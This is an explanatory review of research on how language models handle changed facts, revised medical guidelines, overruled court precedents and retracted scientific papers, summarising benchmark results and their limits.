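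A model may also be able to tell that a fact has probably changed without knowing the new version. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models about 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a football team, and trained a probe to identify the ones that had changed since the model's cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the probe picked out the changed one 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. A model can be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one, and methods based on its confidence or on signs that its answer was wrong were close to chance, at 49% to 56%.

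The models' training text can't cover changes that happened after it ended, so the probe presumably detects how likely a fact is to change, perhaps from the kind of position or how long its holder had been there. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for a baseline based on how changeable the facts were. A system could use a signal like this to choose when to search the web, but not to get the new answer.

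### Which version does a model give by default?

A model may give an outdated answer because it hasn't learned the newer one, or because it has learned the newer one but still gives the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 8,746 handovers of positions such as head of state, company chair and head coach. They asked four pretrained models who held each position, first with no date and then with a date after the handover.

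Without a date in the question, every model gave the old holder a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of cases. Hossain and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the new holder's name was reasonably probable once the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model preferred the old name without the date and the new name with it. Adding a short date prefix to the question produced the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Some of this success came from selecting cases where a date already helped. Most of the other outdated preferences did not meet the test for a conflict, which suggests that the models had learned the newer fact poorly or not at all.

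In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and one model with a later cutoff also had many from 2022 to 2024. This fits the idea that a model gives the old fact when people have had little time to write about the new one, but Hossain and colleagues didn't count how often either name appeared in the training data.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions with at least five different answers each since 2000. The model's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. They scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers compared each answer with the correct answers for every year from 2000 to 2023 and kept the best match. The model therefore often gave an answer that had once been right. Finetuning can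 change the year a model defaults to.

Zhao and colleagues finetuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly for that year, and the questions contained no dates. After finetuning, the model's score for 2022 rose to 27.9 on new questions from different Wikipedia pages. Putting the year and some examples in the prompt gave about the same score (27.4). Finetuning on answers from random years did not make the model's answers more recent. The training therefore seems to have taught the model which of its stored answers to use, rather than new facts.

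The model was easiest to align to 2019, and it even scored better for 2010 when finetuned to 2010 than for 2022 when finetuned to 2022. Zhao and colleagues think that recent facts appear too rarely in the training text, though they did not have the text to check. They also tried training the model to use the most recent year for which it knew an answer. This gave a lower score for 2022 (25.7) but the best score across all years (57.9), so the model gave fewer answers that had never been true.

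Phan and Nguyen found that much newer models still default to old facts. They counted a model as knowing about Vietnam's 2025 reorganisation if it placed at least half of a set of old wards, the smallest administrative units, in the right new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 of the 67 models did. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the best, at 52%. Adding only a month and year to the question raised six models to 100%.

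Where the date appeared also mattered. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the date was in the question and the models could reason first, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. Similarly, in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment, a year in the system prompt changed what the model stated but not its verbs. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish when the present is, while one in the question limits which facts are relevant.

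An old answer can be reasonable, though, because a question that mentions an abolished district may be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the new ward names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, so the old address had apparently prompted their old answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new ward names that had also existed before the reform, so its old answers don't depend on the wording in the same way.

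### Why the newest claim is not always the best supported

A model that always chose the newest version would make different mistakes. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards in a neighbouring province even though the wards' province had kept its name. The models' accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 percentage points. The date seems to have led the models to answer as if there had been a change when there was none.

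The newest page may also contain an old fact, like the financial website that kept publishing June's share prices in July, or it may be wrong. The date of a report shows which period it describes, but not how much evidence it adds. Suppose an office changes hands about once in four years, so the probability of a change in any given week is about 1 in 200. A page then reports that the holder has resigned, and such a report is 50 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds of a resignation from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, so the holder is probably still in office.

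With scientific claims, the underlying fact usually stays the same and only the evidence changes. If earlier trials favour a treatment 100 to 1 and a new, smaller trial counts 3 to 1 against it, the combined evidence still favours the treatment by about 33 to 1. The new trial should change the conclusion very little, even though it is the most recent. A revised medical guideline or a new law, however, is meant to replace the one before it.

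## Do models keep up when scientific or official guidance is revised?

Medicine is a good field for testing how models handle revised guidance, because reviewers and guideline committees publish dated versions of their conclusions. Researchers can check whether a model's answer fits an old version or the one that replaced it.

### From the old text to the model's answer

Very premature babies can develop necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, a non-profit organisation that pools and assesses medical studies, published a review concluding that probiotics prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". In the 2023 update, Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large, high-quality trials. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked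 a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters whether probiotics reduce the risk of the disease. The model answered that they can and cited the 2014 review.

The update rated the evidence for probiotics as weaker than before, but it did not conclude that they are ineffective. The model mistakenly reported the earlier, more confident assessment.

Vladika and colleagues collected 16,501 Cochrane reviews and used GPT-4o mini to turn each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and for 512 of these the verdict had changed. Two annotators checked those 512 by hand. Eight models then answered them without documents or search. The researchers scored the answers once against the previous verdict and once against the latest. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give the three verdicts equal weight.

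| Model | Fit to previous verdicts | Fit to latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |

Six of the eight models matched the previous verdicts better than the latest ones, but by at most 4.8 points. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 in both columns, so most of these models did little better than guessing. The comparison also depends on how readily a model answers "not enough information", which was the previous verdict for 237 questions but is the latest verdict for only 160. A model that always answered "supported" would match 152 of the previous verdicts and 221 of the latest ones, even if its training data included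 none of the newer research. Llama's lead on the latest verdicts could therefore come partly from a tendency to give definite answers.

Vladika and colleagues suspect that older reviews influence models more because they have had more time to spread across the web. They searched OLMo's training text for the title of every review, and the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. But OLMo is one of the two models that fitted the latest verdicts better. Title counts also don't measure how many pages assert each verdict.

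There is better evidence that models know recent medicine less well. On the full set of reviews, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before, although their training text ran to 2023. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gradual decline for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical advice that experts had reversed. All scored at or near 100% on reversals that predated their training by years. On recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters 61%. The recent questions may be harder, but we would also expect this pattern if there is less text about newer findings.

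### Asking for an older guideline

Guan and colleagues also asked models about guidance that is no longer current, using 721 multiple-choice questions built from successive versions of guidelines by the same organisation. One question concerns the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, whose 2022 guideline used only body mass index (BMI), with a threshold of 25, to diagnose obesity in adults. The 2024 guideline requires a second measure, such as waist circumference or body fat, and then an assessment of whether the excess fat has harmed the patient's health.

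The question describes a 45-year-old woman with a BMI of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. The correct answer depends on which guideline the question is about. She has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline, but under the 2022 guideline she is not obese because her BMI is below 25. The options include both answers, two other plausible ones and "I do not know".

Models did much worse when the question named the older guideline. Their accuracy on historical guidance was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 78% of the current questions correctly and 27% of the historical ones, a ratio of 35%.

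This is compatible with the results of Vladika and colleagues, whose models leaned slightly towards old verdicts. Their questions gave no date, so they measured which version a model gives by default. Guan and colleagues named a year and counted the current recommendation as wrong when that year was an earlier one. A model that has learned a mixture of versions and makes little use of dates will do badly on both tests, because it will sometimes give the old version to a user who wants the current one, and vice versa.

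Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidance during training, but ignoring the year in the question would produce much the same pattern. When the question named the current guideline, Llama 3.1 8B chose the current option 55% of the time and the superseded one 25% of the time. If it ignored the year, it would give the same answers to the historical questions, where the superseded option is correct, and get 25% of them right. Its ratio of historical to current accuracy would then be 46%. GPT-5 chose the superseded option less often, so ignoring the year would have given it a ratio of about 21%. Its actual ratio was 47%, so it must have made some use of the year.

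A second test supports this explanation. For each year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations "on or before" that year. A model that knew the history would switch from the old recommendation to the new one when the guideline changed. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models never did.

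When the question named the current guideline, all 14 models that Guan and colleagues tested chose the current option at least about twice as often as the superseded one. The models in the other study had no such lead on the latest verdicts. The wording of the options may have helped the 14 models. In the obesity question, only the current recommendation uses both BMI and waist circumference. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current option matches the hospital's plans almost point by point. A model that had never seen either guideline could choose these options because they sound thorough, and would then get the historical versions of the questions wrong for the same reason.

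Access to search does not reliably fix the problem. With one set of biomedical search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% on current guidance and from 38% to 52% on historical guidance. With another set, its accuracy on current guidance fell to 77%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents, which they think interfered.

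### Noticing a revision and applying it

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the new guidance so that they didn't need to search for it. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revised recommendations from 308 pairs of guideline versions. GPT-5 extracted the changes and checked each one against both versions of the guideline. The revisions fall into 12 types, including additions, removals, replacements and changes to a dose or to which patients should receive a treatment.

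In the main test, a model received the old recommendation, the supporting passages from the new guideline, and the year of each, and had to update the recommendation. GPT-5 then judged each answer on three points.

- *Recognition* means that the answer reflects the main direction of the change.
- *Clinical correctness* means that the answer is consistent with the current recommendation.
- *Full incorporation* means that the answer includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as who qualifies, at what dose and how strongly the guideline recommends it.

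The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap between first and last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
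| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

Some gap is inevitable, because any answer that includes every part of a revision also reflects its direction, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, left out or changed something important in more than a fifth of its answers, although it was given the relevant text. Larger models did better on most of the measures, but within each family of open models the gap did not shrink significantly with size.

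Two physicians assessed 300 of the answers and found a similar gap. They judged that 277 recognised the revision but only 156 applied it in full. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 omitted details but were consistent with current guidance. The prompt had asked for a concise recommendation, which may explain some of the omissions. GPT-5 helped build the benchmark and also judged the answers, which could have biased the results. However, the gap was almost unchanged, at 31.4 points, when GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same Qwen3-4B answers.

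Zeng and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B's errors in more detail and found that it did worst on replacements, where the new guideline gives different advice on the same problem. It recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully applied only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. A removal only requires the model to drop a recommendation, while a replacement requires it to put together the new advice with all its conditions, reusing little of the old text. The results for other revisions fit this explanation, since Qwen fully applied a revision more often when the new recommendation was short and resembled the old one.

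The figure for replacements is uncertain, though, because there were only 73 of them, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. The variation across all 12 types was not statistically significant. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for length, similarity and the years between versions, the odds of fully applying a replacement were about half those for an addition, but this difference was not significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

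Competition between old and new advice explains only a small part of the gap. Qwen kept superseded guidance in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% of its answers were incomplete. Even if every answer that kept old guidance was incomplete, those would be only about one in seven of the incomplete answers. Most of the other incomplete answers left something out or got a detail of the new advice wrong.

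In a second prompt, Zeng and colleagues told Qwen to put the updated evidence ahead of any older guidance that conflicted with it. The share of answers that kept superseded guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But full incorporation only rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the wrong version was seldom the problem, and the prompt did not include an instruction to check that nothing was missing.

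Models gave old guidance most often, in 10.7% of answers, when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. The figure was 3.0% when the revision added guidance, although in those cases there is usually no earlier advice to repeat. Changes in strength or certainty are the most directly related to how well the evidence supports a claim. The guideline may recommend the same treatment more or less firmly than before, so a model can repeat most of the old sentence and miss the only part that changed.

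### Judging the studies behind the guidance

A model that applies a revision accepts a committee's judgement of the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could make that judgement themselves. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model received the studies the reviewers had used, in full where the licence allowed and as abstracts otherwise. It had to decide whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

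The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they seldom gave. No model reached 60% even on questions that relied on a single study, so conflicts between studies can't account for all the errors.

One such question asked whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue. In a trial with Parkinson's patients, fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug, while the smaller fall in the placebo group was not significant. The trial's abstract presented this as a benefit, but a significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two improvements directly and found no difference. All 24 models got the question wrong, and DeepSeek-V3 repeated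 the abstract's comparison.

All the models also failed on a question about a trial of daily COVID-19 testing in schools as an alternative to isolation. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because test data were missing for many staff and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek-V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. Another question concerned a trial of 87 infants, with two cases of necrotising enterocolitis in one group and none in the other. Only DeepSeek-V3 correctly concluded that these numbers were too small to support a conclusion.

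Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak findings. They report that DeepSeek-V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because they used DeepSeek-V3 to decide what each study supported. Accuracy also rose with Cochrane's ratings of the certainty of the evidence, which are independent of the models. But "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are more often correct when the evidence is poor, and the models' reluctance to give those answers may explain some of this trend.

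A more detailed prompt told the models to note each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence on a standard scale. With this prompt, the five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Models trained to reason at length were not consistently better than others, and further training on medical text often made models worse.

Strict marking lowered the scores somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered that an antiseptic lowers newborn deaths, but lost the mark because it put asterisks around the word "lower". Even among answers in the right format, only about 58% were correct on average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

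A model might encode how strong the evidence for a claim is without using that information in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models on clinical claims that each had one of four evidence grades. A probe of the models' internal representations could partly recover the grade, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When asked to state the grade, the models did no better than chance.

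But the signal came largely from the wording of the claims, and a probe trained on some topics or grading systems did not work on others. The probe may therefore have detected how people phrase well-supported claims rather than any assessment of the studies. The signal was at least different from whether a claim was true. The test included 395 once-standard medical practices that trials later overturned, so a claim could have a strong grade and still be false.

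### When a court or committee formally replaces the old rule

In law, a later court overrules a precedent by declaring that it is no longer binding, so nobody has to weigh studies to know that it no longer applies. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 instances in which a US Supreme Court majority explicitly overruled one or more earlier decisions. They gave five models the full text of the overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and tested them on three tasks. The models had to name the overruled cases, confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one, and reject the reverse claim.

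| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

Some errors on the first task were partial. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and a model that named only one of them received no credit. In other cases, models chose a decision that the opinion merely discussed, or one it did not mention at all. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read a 1914 opinion, it answered that the Court had overruled a case from 1925.

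The high scores on the third task are less impressive than they look because the correct answer was always "false". A model that called every claim false would score 100% on that task and zero on the second. Zhang and colleagues think the models simply noticed that an earlier case can't overrule a later one. On the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times.

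GPT-5 did worse on older opinions, naming the overruled cases in 82% of instances since 1954 but in only 35% of the 17 from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to archaic language and citation styles. The test measures how well a model reads an opinion that overrules an earlier case. It doesn't show whether a model would rely on an overruled case when answering from memory, or when a search returns only the overruled opinion.

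Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when a search returns only an outdated document. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added one document based on an official source that had since become outdated. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures were 66% and 75%. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers GPT-5.5 had got right. The models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they generally trusted a document too readily, whether or not it was current.

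Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 reversals for which official sources recorded when the old guidance stopped applying. They showed the models the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid the first time and had lapsed the second. With only the dates to go on, the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also gave the guidance's end date, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

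In the version of the test that gives only the dates, a model has to remember that newer guidance exists and when it took effect. When the prompt also gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that some of the attention heads involved also take part in ordinary date comparisons and in checking whether a number exceeds a threshold. Large models can therefore use an end date reliably, but the old document usually can't include one, because its writers didn't know when it would be replaced.

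## Do models know which findings have been retracted?

Like an outdated guideline, a retracted paper can't include what happened after it was published. The retraction often appears in a separate notice, and older copies of the paper don't mention it. Tests of how models handle retracted papers often mix three questions.

- Does the model know that the journal retracted the paper?
- Does it still accept the paper's finding?
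- Does it mention the retraction when nobody asks?

Knowing that a paper was retracted is separate from judging its claim correctly and from mentioning the retraction. A model may reject the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because large studies found no link, without knowing that *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper. It may know that a journal retracted a paper for plagiarism and still be right to accept the finding. Or it may know about a retraction but leave it out because the user only asked for a summary.

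### Thousands of reports without a warning

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether a model would mention a paper's retraction or other reliability problems without being asked. From 56,705 records of retracted or questioned papers, they selected 217 that had received the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. The problems with these papers were the most likely to be covered in a model's training data. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of the papers, and the rest had corrections, formal expressions of concern or serious criticism elsewhere.

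In September 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the title and abstract of each paper. They asked it 30 times per paper to rate the quality on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research. None of the resulting 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a related error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

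The 27 lowest-rated papers averaged less than 2.5 stars, but the criticisms in the reports were for other reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty. Two other records, included by mistake, had a retraction notice in place of the abstract and averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Their ratings may have been low because of the notices or because there was no research to assess.

In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Thelwall told The Scientist that the team didn't ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do". The reports therefore show what the model mentions without being asked, but not whether it knew about the retractions.

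### Do models still accept the findings?

In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those problems don't undermine the result. About 66% of the 610 answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. Another 11% called it debated or uncertain, and 23% called it unestablished, unsupported or false. Only seven answers plainly said the claim was false.

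The model affirmed 12 of the claims all ten times. One was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model consistently expressed doubt about five claims, three of which concerned COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that its training data included a lot about these topics or that OpenAI had added safeguards for them.

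The 66% has no baseline, because the model wasn't asked about similar claims from valid papers. If it affirmed 90% of those, the retractions would have had some effect on its beliefs, and if it affirmed 66%, they would have had none. Most of the retracted claims are also hard to check, and some may be true.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, provide further examples of retracted claims in a model's memory. They collected 141 claims from 91 papers that were in a public training collection and were later retracted. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave the paper's answer to more than 84% of the questions about these claims. They had used the same model to select the questions, discarding claims it did not answer consistently, so this figure is not a rate of belief. Llama 3, which played no part in the selection, gave the paper's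 exact answer to 76% to 85% of the questions. However, many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so a guess could match the paper's answer. The journals also retracted these papers after 2024, so the models had little chance to learn of the retractions.

### Asking directly about a retraction

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 papers from the earlier set, all retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

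GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Together, the models recognised 36 different retracted papers, and all three recognised the same 14. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number recognised by all three would have been about 0.5. Thelwall concludes that the models had learned something relevant in training.

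The models may have learned that a paper was notorious, but not the reasons given in its retraction notice. Their explanations for retractions were usually at least partly wrong, and when they cited a journal volume, the number was almost always wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to problems with reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the notice, the paper misrepresented where the materials came from, how the researchers took the measurements and how they processed the data.

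Thelwall also tested how often the models wrongly call valid papers retracted, using 34,070 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. With the full text in the prompt, the three models together made this mistake 55 times (GPT OSS 40, Gemma 15) and correctly answered "not retracted" 48,977 times. In almost 47,000 other cases, a model gave no answer or didn't follow the required format. With only the title and abstract, the models made the mistake 28 times and answered correctly about 48,800 times, so about 0.06% of these answers were wrong.

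The 0.06% false alarm rate shows that these models seldom discredit an ordinary valid paper. That alone doesn't show that they can tell valid papers from retracted ones, since a program that always answered "not retracted" would never raise a false alarm. But the models also recognised roughly 15% of retracted papers on average, a far higher rate, so an answer of "retracted" does carry some information.

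Even so, most such answers could be wrong in practice, because retractions are rare. Suppose journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers, about the share that *Dead Science Walking* (2026) predicts among the papers cited by a system that searches broadly. A model with these rates would recognise 30 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 57 of the valid papers, so only about a third of the papers it flagged would be retracted. An answer of "not retracted" would be even less informative, lowering the probability of a retraction only from 0.20% to 0.17%.

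The comparison also favours the models, because the retracted papers were famous and the valid ones were not. A model could do fairly well by answering "retracted" whenever a paper sounds controversial. A better test would include valid papers that resemble the retracted ones, as a study by Konradin Metze and colleagues did. In 2025 they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which papers were retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list contained 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions of any researcher in Retraction Watch's ranking, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

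On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts. They seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation, which is sensible when judging how far to trust a paper but doesn't establish whether a journal retracted it. When Metze and colleagues questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had changed, and in some the chatbots now called a paper "worth double-checking" instead of giving a verdict.

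A model might also call a paper retracted because it finds mistakes in it. Thelwall checked this by asking the models whether the valid articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. They answered yes for most articles, and Gemma for at least 97% in every journal. Since they almost never called these articles retracted, finding errors is probably not what leads them to mistakenly call a valid article retracted.

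### Systems that can search

A system with search can check whether a paper has been retracted, so it needn't rely on what the model learned in training. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) compared the free versions of nine systems between June and September 2025. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus are designed for searching research papers. The other six are general chatbots, several of which can search the web.

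The test covered the ten most cited retracted papers and five retracted shortly before the study. For each paper, the researchers asked each system for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. A system passed only if all five answers were acceptable.

| System | Passed (of 15 papers) | Included the paper in an overview without a warning | Ratings that changed when the question was repeated |
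|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 22.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 10.7% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25.3% |

The research tools did worst, but the scoring is strict and partly depends on what a system happens to cite. An overview that omitted the retracted paper counted as correct, even if the system had failed to find it. Calling a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that miss recent retractions, but they didn't test this. They also didn't separate answers based on a web search from answers based on memory.

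Two smaller tests support the idea that missing data is part of the problem. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to its report, *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five. Other changes to the product could have contributed to the drop, but this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test.

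For *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre searched for a breast cancer paper that a journal had retracted in May 2025. SciSpace offered a copy without the retraction notice, and when the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper didn't discuss one. They traced this failure to the old file.

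However, models don't always mention a retraction, even when it is marked on the document they are given. The librarian Aaron Tay tested this in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* by uploading a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised the paper without mentioning the stamp. Google's NotebookLM also tended to miss it unless Tay asked about a retraction.

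Tay also compared how research tools handled a widely discussed retraction and an obscure one. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged only the widely discussed one, perhaps because it drew on other papers that mentioned the retraction. Undermind flagged only the obscure one, where its database had "RETRACTED" in the paper's title. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" modes, which search the general web at length, flagged both. Two papers are too few to estimate how often the tools fail.

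Some chatbots warn about retractions without being asked. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one, so citing a retracted paper was not itself a mistake. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and mentioned a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used 69 of the papers and mentioned 32 retractions. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, without a warning, and invented references in 82 of its answers. None of the models called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

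Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the models released in late 2026. The most recent evidence is two examples from October, in McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026). They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper retracted in 2017. When they asked about a protein that regulates the immune system, the "one authoritative citation" it recommended was a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Asking for trustworthy sources therefore doesn't always prevent such failures, though two examples can't show how common they are.

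### Why do models miss retractions?

Researchers have tested the knowledge cutoff most thoroughly as an explanation for these failures. In the 2025 study, all but eight of the 217 papers had drawn serious published concerns before GPT-4o mini's cutoff in October 2023. In the 2026 study, every retraction came at least nine months before the cutoffs that Thelwall identified for the models. Cutoffs therefore can't explain most of the failures in these two studies, although they may explain why models miss newer retractions.

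Alternatively, models might have learned about retractions but not mention them. The 2026 study tested this with direct questions, and the models still missed more than 80% of the retractions. They often replied that the title and abstract did not indicate a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the prompt instead of what they had learned in training. Thelwall suggests that they may have lost the information or stored it in a way that a title and abstract don't retrieve. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, for example by asking about the same retractions in several ways.

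The form of retraction notices may also affect what models learn. *Retracted: Dense Convolutional Neural Network for Detection of Cancer from CT Images* (2023) was published separately from the paper it retracts. It reports that someone manipulated the publication and peer-review process, but apart from the title, it doesn't mention what the paper found. A model trained on the notice could learn to connect that title with the word "retracted" without becoming any less confident in the finding.

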